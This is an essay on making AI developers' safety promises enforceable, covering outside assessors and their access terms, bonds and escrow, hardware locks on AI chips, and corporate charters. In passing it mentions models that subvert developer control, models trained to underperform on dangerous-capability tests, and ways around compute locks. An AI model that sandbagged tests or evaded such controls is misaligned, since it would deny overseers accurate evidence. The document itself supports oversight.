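METR was by then well into an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but that METR received more access than it had expected, including test scores for unreleased models.

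The results contradicted Anthropic's public risk report from August, in which the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was above it. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

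The difference matters because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. The timing doesn't prove that METR's review prompted the statement.

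METR had already published criticism in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026). It found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion that the risk was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to update the public report, and kept both the original and the updated review online so readers could see what METR had said before any correction. Other monitors should also keep their original reviews online.

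Redaction was a much bigger problem in November. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, identify the redactions that mattered and list much of the evidence it couldn't discuss. But it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

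An older review had worse formal terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic removed nothing, but the review relied only on the company's internal report and so contained fewer secrets to remove. As monitors get deeper access, companies will probably want more redactions, and a rule about who decides them becomes more important. A veto is harmful even if the company rarely uses it, because the public can't tell how many reports it has blocked.

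The writer SE Gyges rejected the whole arrangement a month before Anthropic announced it, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

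METR has contradicted Anthropic in public, which is decent evidence against the charge that it can't be independent. The charge that it lacks authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic invited METR in and can end the arrangement. The White House accord requires an outside auditor or evaluator but doesn't name one, so Anthropic could replace METR and still meet that requirement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, adds that the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't.

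In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because companies don't make standard safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Nobody yet has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to asking a monitor to certify that a model is safe. It applies much less to a promise such as publishing certain test results seven days before a release, which a monitor could check by comparing dates.

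### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised in September 2026 to give outside researchers "employee level" access. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The access appears much more restrictive than Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit research lab, describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

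| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and term | Six people; ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | Whether models subvert their developers' control | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour |
| What the company can keep out | Sensitive information in set categories | Confidential information, and unattested information from staff | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
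| What the monitor can disclose about limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions and refused attestations affected its findings | Requests that OpenAI refused, and how limits affected its findings |

The term "attestation" comes from an unusual clause in Apollo's agreement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The clause may prevent errors, since employees can be mistaken, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence from the people most likely to know about a breach. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

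OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Its principles for assessors already included time to fix problems before a report comes out (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is normal for a security flaw that outsiders could exploit, but it is less justified for a finding that the company broke a promise, because a few more weeks of secrecy won't repair the breach.

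A designer could reuse some of Transluce's terms. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing and workspace. The full, unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes to the same committee. So at least one body that can question management will see what the public can't. But OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on every request for further access. The published terms include no protection against early termination. OpenAI could also get rid of a troublesome assessor by letting the six-week pilot end and declining to agree on the larger assessment that the two intend for early 2027.

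The other assessments have different purposes. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind to date, and will set its own priorities within the agreed limits on access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than assessment, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The possibility of a purchase gives a company another way to influence its assessor, even if nobody intends that.

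OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which they plausibly do. Mowshowitz objects that the company didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge and appears to be retreating from it. If that is right, OpenAI is keeping the vaguer of two overlapping promises and quietly letting the stronger one lapse. The pilot could also be a first step towards the access Altman described, but he set no deadline after which outsiders could call the pledge broken.

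The right to describe limits has already proved useful. Apollo insisted on this right, which it calls "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). On 4 December, less than three weeks after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The restrictions might leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. Under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, the public would probably have learned of this months later, if at all.

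Google and Meta joined these two companies in a pilot early in 2026, in which all four gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR stated that, except where noted, no redaction had hidden anything important to its conclusions. The pilot covered a single month, so it couldn't show whether any of the companies changed its behaviour afterwards.

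### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Monitors learn much from employees, who may stop talking to them if they think they could lose their jobs for it. On 9 October 2026, five weeks before it announced its assessors, OpenAI said that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

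OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's statements to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

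Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and a researcher who talks to an evaluator every week may reasonably be unsure what they are allowed to share. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, a colleague who has read both could easily decide to tell the next evaluator as little as possible.

A monitoring agreement can reduce that uncertainty by stating what employees may tell the monitor without asking permission, and through which channel. It can also bar the company from punishing anyone for using that channel, and let someone outside management decide whether a disputed conversation fell within the rules. The company should have to tell the monitor when it dismisses a person the monitor has interviewed, so that the monitor can ask for the reason while it still has access.

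## Bonds, escrow and other security that is forfeited

To back a promise with a bond, a company in advance pledges money or another asset, which it forfeits if it breaks a stated condition. An outside party usually holds the asset until the promise ends, an arrangement called escrow. Without a bond, a monitor can report that the company has abandoned its promise, but the company loses nothing unless somebody reacts.

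### Hostages, and companies too poor to pay

Rulers once gave their children as security for agreements. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* tells how the English nobleman John Marshal gave King Stephen his second son, William, as a guarantee that he would keep an agreement. John used the time to bring in supplies and troops for a siege. When Stephen came back and threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had another son and could make more. Stephen had overestimated what the hostage was worth to John, and he couldn't bring himself to carry out the threat. Modern bonds also fail when the security is worth less to the party that posted it than the holder assumed, or when the holder is unwilling to take it.

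In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea of hostages to business. He observed that credible commitments appear mainly where someone has made a specialised investment that can't be reversed. For example, a supplier that builds a factory to make parts for one buyer depends on that buyer once the factory is finished. The buyer can reassure the supplier by pledging something it would lose if it left the deal.

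People who rely on an AI safety pledge can be in the supplier's position. Anthropic's pause pledge seems to have helped it recruit people who cared about safety. When the company dropped the pledge, they couldn't get back the years they had spent working there, and they held nothing of Anthropic's as security.

A bond also deals with a limit on fines and lawsuits, which can't take more than a company has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who faces a liability of $100,000 and treats it exactly like a liability of $30,000. Such a party takes too many risks and too little care. In Shavell's model, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises

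x + q(x)h

where x is the cost of care, q(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. If a company's assets, y, are smaller than h, and it cares only about its average outcome, it minimises x + q(x)y instead.

Suppose an AI developer worth $1 billion could cause a $10 billion disaster, and spending $20 million on safeguards would cut the chance from 2% to 1%. The safeguards would save society $100 million on average. But they would save the developer only $10 million, because it can't lose more than it owns, so it doesn't buy them.

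Shavell considers several remedies, including compulsory liability insurance, which brings in an insurer with enough money to pay. It works well if the insurer can observe how careful the company is and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise, the company may take less care than it did when its own assets were at risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such requirements can keep out parties with few assets, which may be undesirable.

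A bond ensures that the pledged asset is still there if the company breaks its commitment, though it doesn't add to the company's wealth. The terms should forbid the company from insuring itself against forfeiture, since an insured company would lose little by withdrawing.

### Setting up the bond

To back its audit promise with a bond, the imaginary developer from earlier has to decide what asset to post, who will hold it, what event triggers forfeiture, who determines whether that event has happened, when the asset is released and who receives the money if it is forfeited.

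Cash and short-term government debt are the simplest assets to use as security, because they keep their value when the company is in trouble. The company's own shares don't, and the company can issue more of them. Shares that executives own personally have the advantage of putting the loss on the people who decide whether to withdraw. The security can also be something the company or state has received and would have to give back, as when a state must return nuclear supplies after withdrawing from some agreements.

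The holder should be a bank or trust company with no other stake in the outcome, and the terms should keep the asset from going to the AI company's other creditors if it goes bankrupt.

Forfeiture should depend on a dated fact, such as whether the company gave any customer access to a new model before the auditor filed a signed report that testing was complete. The company should also forfeit the money if it rewrites its promise to remove or weaken that duty before the release date. Otherwise it could amend the text, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge, and ask for its money back. The same rule should apply if a subsidiary or buyer releases the model instead.

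An adjudicator then has to decide whether the event has happened, and needs a fixed term, access to the monitor's unredacted findings and a deadline. King Stephen's problem suggests that the holder should pay out unless the adjudicator certifies by a set date that the company kept its promise. That way, an adjudicator who wants to avoid a fight can't protect the company by doing nothing.

A bond has to be held through the period in which the developer would most like to withdraw, and then for as long as it takes to discover a breach. If outsiders would need eighteen months to learn that the developer had shown its auditor nothing, the bond has to be held for at least eighteen months after the promise ends.

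The recipient of a forfeited bond shouldn't be the adjudicator, a rival, or a charity the company would have funded anyway. The public treasury, otherwise the obvious choice, would have been a bad recipient in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, because the government would have collected the bond as a reward for forcing the company to drop its restrictions.

### What a $1 billion bond costs and deters

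Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer pledges $1 billion and that tying up the money costs 8% a year. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, measures this kind of cost as the gap between what a company could earn on its capital and what the pledged asset earns. Suppose also that the adjudicator rules once a year, wrongly forfeits an honest company's bond 2% of the time and misses 30% of true withdrawals.

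An honest company pays $80 million a year for the tied-up money and loses an average of $20 million a year to wrongful forfeiture (a 2% chance of losing $1 billion), for a total of $100 million a year. Over five years, it has about a one in ten chance of losing the whole bond despite keeping its word, so it will want a right of appeal.

A developer that leaves forfeits $700 million on average (70% of $1 billion). It would lose an average of $20 million by staying, so leaving costs it an extra $680 million, which is F in the earlier formula. That exceeds the $500 million it would gain by dropping its promise, so it stays even if no customer or investor reacts.

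To find the smallest bond that would work, a designer can use

B = (G − pL) / (1 − m − w)

where m is the share of withdrawals the adjudicator misses and w is the rate of wrongful forfeiture. If nobody else reacts, pL is zero and the bond has to be about $735 million. If outsiders' reactions already cost the developer $300 million on average, a bond of $294 million is enough, and it costs an honest company only about $29 million a year.

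A stricter adjudicator allows a smaller bond but wrongly rules against honest companies more often. The table shows the bond needed under three adjudicators to deter a company from pursuing the $500 million gain when nobody else reacts.

| Adjudicator | Wrongly forfeits | Misses | Bond needed | Yearly cost to an honest company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.5% | 50% | $1,010m | $86m |
| Middling | 2% | 30% | $735m | $74m |
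| Strict | 10% | 10% | $625m | $113m |

The required bond is smallest under the strict adjudicator, but this arrangement still costs the most for a company that keeps its promise. Wording the forfeiture event more clearly would help more than strictness, because it reduces both kinds of error.

Bonds work badly when the gain from leaving, G, can rise suddenly. If a government threatened the developer with $3 billion in losses for keeping its promise, the bond would have to be about $4.4 billion and would cost an honest company $441 million a year. In ordinary years, nearly all of that money would be wasted. A company that gives up its bond may also tell customers that it has paid what it owed, and if they accept this, L falls just as F takes effect. Bonds therefore suit promises with a moderate and fairly predictable G, such as a delay of a few months for testing.

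A company can reduce the yearly cost by buying a surety bond, in which a specialist insurer promises to pay if the company defaults and then seeks repayment from the company. Texas oil and gas producers typically paid between 1% and 2.5% of the bond's value each year, according to Boomhower. At 2%, a $1 billion bond would cost $20 million a year instead of $80 million, though an insurer might well charge more because it has never priced such a promise before. Payment after a default would then depend on the insurer.

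### Coal companies that vouched for themselves

US law requires coal companies to restore the land they mine and to provide security so that the government can do the work if they don't. *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by Congress's auditing office, the GAO, counted about $10.2 billion of this security in 2017. Surety bonds made up about three quarters of it, and collateral such as cash deposits about 12%. The remaining 12% or so were self-bonds, which are guarantees backed only by the mining company's own finances.

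A company that self-bonds sets no money aside, so the bond is worth least when the government needs it. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that three of the largest US coal companies, Peabody Energy, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with roughly $3.6 billion of self-bonds between them. GAO found that regulators had trouble getting a replacement once a company no longer qualified to self-bond. This is to be expected, since by then the company has little money to pledge.

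The public didn't pay for all of this. Bankrupt companies had to replace their self-bonds with safer guarantees before they could go back into business, and the national total of self-bonds fell from $3.86 billion in mid-2016 to nearly $1 billion, according to Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine ‘self-bonds’*. In August 2016 the federal mining regulator advised states to stop accepting new self-bonds. GAO urged Congress to abolish them, but recorded in February 2026 that Congress had not done so.

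An AI company that promises to pay $1 billion if it breaks a commitment, but sets no money aside, has issued a self-bond. Regulators could make the coal companies replace their self-bonds because nobody can mine without a permit, but no one has similar leverage over an AI company that has made a voluntary promise.

Surety bonds have a problem too, which is that a regulator may not collect on them if doing so would make the insurer insolvent. Regulators do collect on security of this kind, and IEEFA, an energy finance research group, cites GAO's count of more than 450 forfeitures from July 2007 to June 2016. But *Too Liable To Regulate* (Macey, Baer and Drall, 2026) describes a case in which West Virginia did not. Indemnity National underwrites about 70% of the state's coal reclamation bonds. In 2020, ERP Environmental Fund, a large mining company it had bonded, laid off its workforce. The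 state declined to forfeit the bonds because it concluded that doing so would probably make Indemnity insolvent, and it never pursued payment from Indemnity.

Macey and colleagues see the same reluctance towards Diversified Energy, which owned roughly 68,000 oil and gas wells. They estimate that plugging the wells would cost at least $3.3 billion, about three times the company's 2023 revenue. Pennsylvania settled for an agreement that the company would plug fifty wells a year. At that rate, plugging Diversified's existing wells in the state would take about 740 years. The researchers infer that regulators fear bankrupting the company and inheriting its wells. They recommend bonds that set aside, from the start, enough liquid assets to cover the full cost of plugging.

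The adjudicator of an AI bond could face similar pressure. A government that runs systems on a developer's models has a reason not to take a sum that would ruin that developer. This is an argument for an adjudicator outside government, and for a bond large enough to hurt the company if forfeited but not to bankrupt it.

Even legally required bonds are often far too small. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a budget watchdog, the minimum bond for all of an operator's wells on federal land in one state is $500,000, while the average well costs $71,000 to plug and clean up. An operator with a hundred average wells in one state could therefore post a bond covering about 7% of the cost, unless the government demanded more.

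Companies also sell their liabilities. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman find in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells are especially likely to pass to companies with lower revenue, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after a transfer. An AI developer could similarly move a model to a partner that has posted no bond, so the forfeiture event has to cover buyers and subsidiaries.

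### The Texas drilling bonds

The best evidence that bonds change behaviour comes from Texas. An oil or gas well that has stopped producing can contaminate groundwater until someone plugs it with cement. A small operator could avoid paying for this by going out of business, leaving the state to plug its "orphan" wells.

During the 1990s, most Texas operators with a good compliance record paid a $100 annual fee instead of posting a bond. A 2001 law ended that option. Each operator had to comply at its next annual licence renewal. Renewal dates depended on when the firm had first applied, so whether it faced the new rule early or late in 2002 was close to chance. Boomhower used this staggered start to separate the rule's effect on firms' decisions from the effects of oil prices and other changes.

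The bonds were small, at $2 per foot of well depth or a flat $25,000 to $250,000 depending on the number of wells. Almost all operators bought them from insurers, which could charge more than 10% to 15% a year if a firm was financially weak or had a poor safety record.

About 6% of producers left the industry at once, in addition to the 9% or so that would normally leave in a year. The exit rate rose by about 12 percentage points among the smallest two fifths of firms, about 5 points among the next two fifths, and not at all among the largest fifth. The firms that left had 42% more rule violations per well than those that stayed. They were also more than twice as likely to have wells that would cost over two years' revenue to plug.

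Before the law, 7.8% of firms leaving the industry abandoned unplugged wells, and afterwards that share fell by about half. Well blowouts also fell sharply, including among firms that stayed in business throughout, so the improvement didn't come only from bad operators leaving. The evidence for these environmental results is weaker than the evidence on departures, because it compares several years before the law with several years after it, and something else could have changed in between. Boomhower looked for other new Texas rules that might explain the results and found no obvious candidate, and blowouts in neighbouring Louisiana showed no similar sudden drop.

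The published version, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), reports that environmental outcomes improved greatly among small firms and that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. The American Economic Association's summary, *Risky business* (2019), adds that violations of water protection rules hardly changed among large drillers. Shavell's theory predicts this, because the large companies already had enough assets to lose.

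The bonds didn't end the problem. Texas still has a growing number of orphan wells, Oil & Gas Watch reports.

### From legal duties to voluntary pledges

All of these bonds secure legal duties. A Texas driller had to plug its wells with or without a bond, and it needed the bond to keep its licence. An AI company that makes a voluntary pledge can refuse to post a bond and keep operating. Under a similar voluntary arrangement, the firms that left the Texas industry would not have signed.

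So the Texas results can't predict how many AI companies would accept a bond, or how much they would pledge. A company that chooses its own bond will be tempted to make it large enough to earn good publicity but smaller than its gain from leaving. The results are more useful for judging how companies behave after posting a substantial bond. Firms that stayed in Texas appear to have become more careful, but insurers were also watching them and setting their premiums. A cash deposit would not bring that scrutiny.

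Voluntary bonds can still give customers information about developers' plans. If three developers each pledge $700 million behind the same audit promise and a fourth refuses, the refusal is some evidence that the fourth may not plan to keep the promise, though it may just be short of cash. Tying up money costs a young company more than it costs Google, so a bond of the same size for everyone would favour the richest developers. Scaling the bond to each company's own gain from leaving would be fairer, and the formula also requires it.

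The state can also spend a well bond on plugging the well. No payment can recall a model once its weights have been published, so a bond behind a promise about release can work only by deterrence, and it does nothing more to prevent the harm once the company has decided to forfeit it.

### Chips that hold their owner to a rule

A company could instead temporarily give up the ability to break its promise. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this with the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models.

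Each chip, or small group of chips, would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can read all the data and instructions going in and out. This "guarantee processor" can sign statements about what the chip has done, such as how much computation went into training a model. It can also block any operation that breaks a set of rules. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, including the one it uses to sign statements. The designers could also have it destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

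Petrie and colleagues describe several uses, of which the "binding commitment" is closest to a bond. The owner locks its chips to a rule of its choice for a fixed period, during which it can't remove the rule and other parties can verify that the lock is in place. Owners would promise to renew each lock some time before it expires, so that a failure to renew would give the others some warning. Rivals that don't trust each other could take turns locking a portion of their chips.

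To enforce a limit on training, each processor would attach a signed receipt to its results recording how much computation had gone into them. The next processor would add its own computation to the total, and the chips would not run any step that took the total over the limit. Chips might enforce the audit promise in a similar way, by running a new model for customers only after the auditor has signed it cryptographically.

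A lock of this kind doesn't depend on p, because nobody has to notice a breach for the rule to apply. It also still works when G jumps. The company can leave early only by getting other chips, so it has to pay for the replacements and accept the delay. An honest company loses flexibility. Karnofsky's objection that nobody can foresee the right rules is strongest here, because a company that discovers a mistake in the rule may have to live with it until the lock expires, which favours short terms.

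As of April 2025, this was still a research proposal, though some of its parts existed. AI chips already had "confidential computing" features that encrypt data and can prove some facts about a chip's configuration. These features didn't yet work for jobs spread over many chips, which is how companies train large models, although Nvidia had suggested its next generation would support this. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of the full design was feasible, but thought that strong physical security and good verification methods could take several years. Early versions might rely on locks, seals and cameras.

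Software updates are a harder problem because the processors need them to fix security flaws, but whoever can approve an update might be able to use it to remove the rule. Petrie and colleagues think early versions probably can't restrict what future updates contain. An owner's lock would then be only as trustworthy as the people who approve its updates, so someone besides the owner must also approve them.

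The chips also can't verify everything a safety commitment covers. They can count computation, but they can't detect whether someone searching for software flaws means to repair or exploit them. No automatic test reliably shows whether a model is dangerous, especially if its developer has trained it to do badly on the test. A developer might get around a size limit by training several smaller models and combining them, though probably with worse results.

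Finally, a lock restricts only the chips that have it. A developer could lock 50,000 chips, publish the proof, and train the forbidden model on other chips rented from a cloud provider. Outsiders would need a reliable count of all the computing power available to the company to learn much from the lock about what the company was doing.

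## Company charters and trustees

A chip lock temporarily removes a decision from a company's control. A company can do something similar by moving a promise from its policies into its charter, the document it files with a state to incorporate. The charter sets out the company's purpose and who controls it.

### How a charter differs from a policy

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, like most large American corporations. A Delaware board can change a safety policy at a single meeting without telling anyone. But to change the charter, the board must propose an amendment, shareholders with a majority of the votes must approve it, and the company must file the new text with the state, which sells copies to anyone who asks.

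Changes to even a private company's charter can be traced. Willison (2026), using copies that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware, found that Anthropic's 2021 charter gave its purpose as developing AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions, up to 2024, ended with "for the long term benefit of humanity" instead.

The earlier formula for exit cost treats a company as one decision-maker. But a charter amendment needs several decision-makers to agree, and one of them may have nothing to gain from it. For example, the $500 million that the hypothetical developer would make from an early release wouldn't tempt someone who receives none of it.

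Outsiders usually can't sue over a broken policy unless a contract or statute makes it binding. Shareholders can sue a company that violates its charter, but Delaware restricts lawsuits over the duty specific to public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies whose charters oblige directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. To sue directors for neglecting that duty, shareholders must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a US stock exchange, 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Members of the public can't sue on the grounds that they would benefit from the stated purpose.

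### Five locks, from weakest to strongest

A purpose clause states what the company is for. The law firm Faegre Drinker explains that directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the stated purpose. This duty gives directors who want to delay a risky model a legal defence against angry investors, but it does little to make other directors delay one, because directors satisfy it if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that some sensible person could approve.

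Requiring a supermajority vote makes the purpose clause harder to remove. If removal takes two thirds of the votes, shareholders with slightly more than a third can block it. The protection disappears if those shareholders sell or change their minds.

A company can also issue a special share whose holder must approve certain actions, such as a merger or a change to the company's purpose. Issuing more ordinary stock doesn't weaken this veto. But the veto only helps if its holder is willing to use it, and a founder who holds the share can agree to the change.

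Independent trustees solve part of that problem if they hold the special share, have no financial stake and owe a duty to the purpose. They also need information, money for lawyers and protection from dismissal.

A commitment is hardest for a company to drop alone when a regulator must consent, because the company can't appoint the regulator or buy it out. But regulators often have only a right to advance notice, which is considerably weaker than a right to refuse. Governments also have their own aims. The Pentagon, for example, pressed Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use.

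This ranking assumes competent drafting. A trustee whom the founders can replace at will is a weaker lock than a two-thirds vote.

### Delaware lowers the vote

Until 2020, a company needed the approval of two thirds of its outstanding voting stock to become a public benefit corporation or to stop being one, according to the State of Delaware's *2019 Delaware Code* (2019). On 16 July 2020 the governor signed amendments that removed this requirement with immediate effect, according to Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). A simple majority is now enough. The amendments also abolished the right of some objecting shareholders to demand a buyout at a price set by a court.

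Suppose founders who cared about a company's purpose held 35% of the votes, and everyone else wanted to drop that purpose. On 15 July the founders could have blocked the change, because it needed two thirds of the votes. By 17 July the other 65% was enough to pass it, although nobody had amended the company's charter or sold a share.

The founders would have been safe if they had written the two-thirds vote into the charter. The majority rule is only a default, as Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2020) notes, and a charter can require a larger vote. Under Delaware law, removing that requirement takes the same larger vote. Drafters should therefore write out every protection in full, even one the law already provides.

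Delaware had a decent reason for the change. Goodwin explains that the old rule had discouraged some companies from becoming public benefit corporations because investors worried they couldn't get out.

### Etsy lets its certification go

Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade goods, faced that choice under the old rule. In 2012 it earned B Corp certification, which the non-profit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. Certification is separate from the legal status of a public benefit corporation, but B Lab required certified Delaware companies to adopt that status within a few years.

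Etsy listed its shares in 2015 as an ordinary corporation. In 2017, under pressure from an activist investor, it replaced its chief executive and cut staff. That November it announced that it would not convert to a public benefit corporation, and it let its B Corp certification lapse. Conversion would have required a two-thirds vote from shareholders who had bought into an ordinary company.

Etsy's departure was public and easy to date. But B Lab could only withdraw its certification, and Etsy chose to lose that rather than change its charter. By B Lab's deadline, Etsy had benefited from the certification for five years and had acquired public shareholders whose consent it needed to change the charter. A certifier that wants a binding charter commitment should require it before granting certification.

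### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the founders insisted on an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission and integrity. This arrangement lasted about 25 years. Because the merger agreement established it, its strength depended on the agreement's terms and on who could enforce them.

The first big test came after Ben & Jerry's announced in 2021 that it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever arranged to sell the local business to an Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, and Fortune (2022) reported that Ben & Jerry's sued to block the deal, arguing that it violated the agreement. A judge refused to stop the sale, and the two sides settled in December 2022.

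In a second lawsuit, begun in November 2024, Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of silencing its political statements and, in later versions of the complaint, of a "coordinated effort" to strip the board of its powers, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). Unilever replied that it had acted within its contractual rights. It then spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which inherited the dispute.

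By late January 2026, six of the eight members of Ben & Jerry's board had gone, and the two who remained were linked to Magnum and Unilever. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that new, retroactive nine-year term limits removed three of the six, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. Magnum maintains that directors had become "ineligible" and that the agreement allowed its actions. ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026) sets out both sides' readings. Mittal has also sued Unilever for defamation, alleging that it threatened to announce that she was being removed for financial misconduct unless she left voluntarily.

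Ben & Jerry's charitable foundation joined the main lawsuit after its funding stopped (McQuiston, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*). But on 21 August Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that neither the independent directors nor the foundation had the right to sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf (DairyReporter, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*). Disputes over payments and the board's governance continue, with Magnum as the main defendant.

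Magnum may yet lose on those points, but the independent directors have already lost their seats, and a win several years late might not restore much. Magnum got this far without repealing the social mission, so a designer has to protect the rules on trustees' terms, eligibility and removal as firmly as the purpose itself. The rules should also state that trustees can sue in their own right, including after someone tries to remove them. The company should have to pay their legal costs, because few people will serve if they might have to defend their reputation against a multinational at their own expense.

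### OpenAI's non-profit and the two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit and later created a for-profit arm, which the non-profit controlled. On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was reinstated, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run the company without the staff and money that might have followed him.

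In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its non-profit's oversight of the business. That plan faced a stronger check from state attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a non-profit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran his own. In 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control.

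The company completed a revised restructuring that October. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation and dropped its cap on investors' profits. Both attorneys general agreed not to object, in return for commitments.

According to OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the non-profit holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the non-profit's written approval to change its mission or to weaken the Class N rights, "including by way of merger or otherwise". That phrase closes a common gap, since a company can sometimes escape its charter by merging into a new company with a different one.

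The company's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The safety committee remains part of the non-profit. It can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot serve on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.

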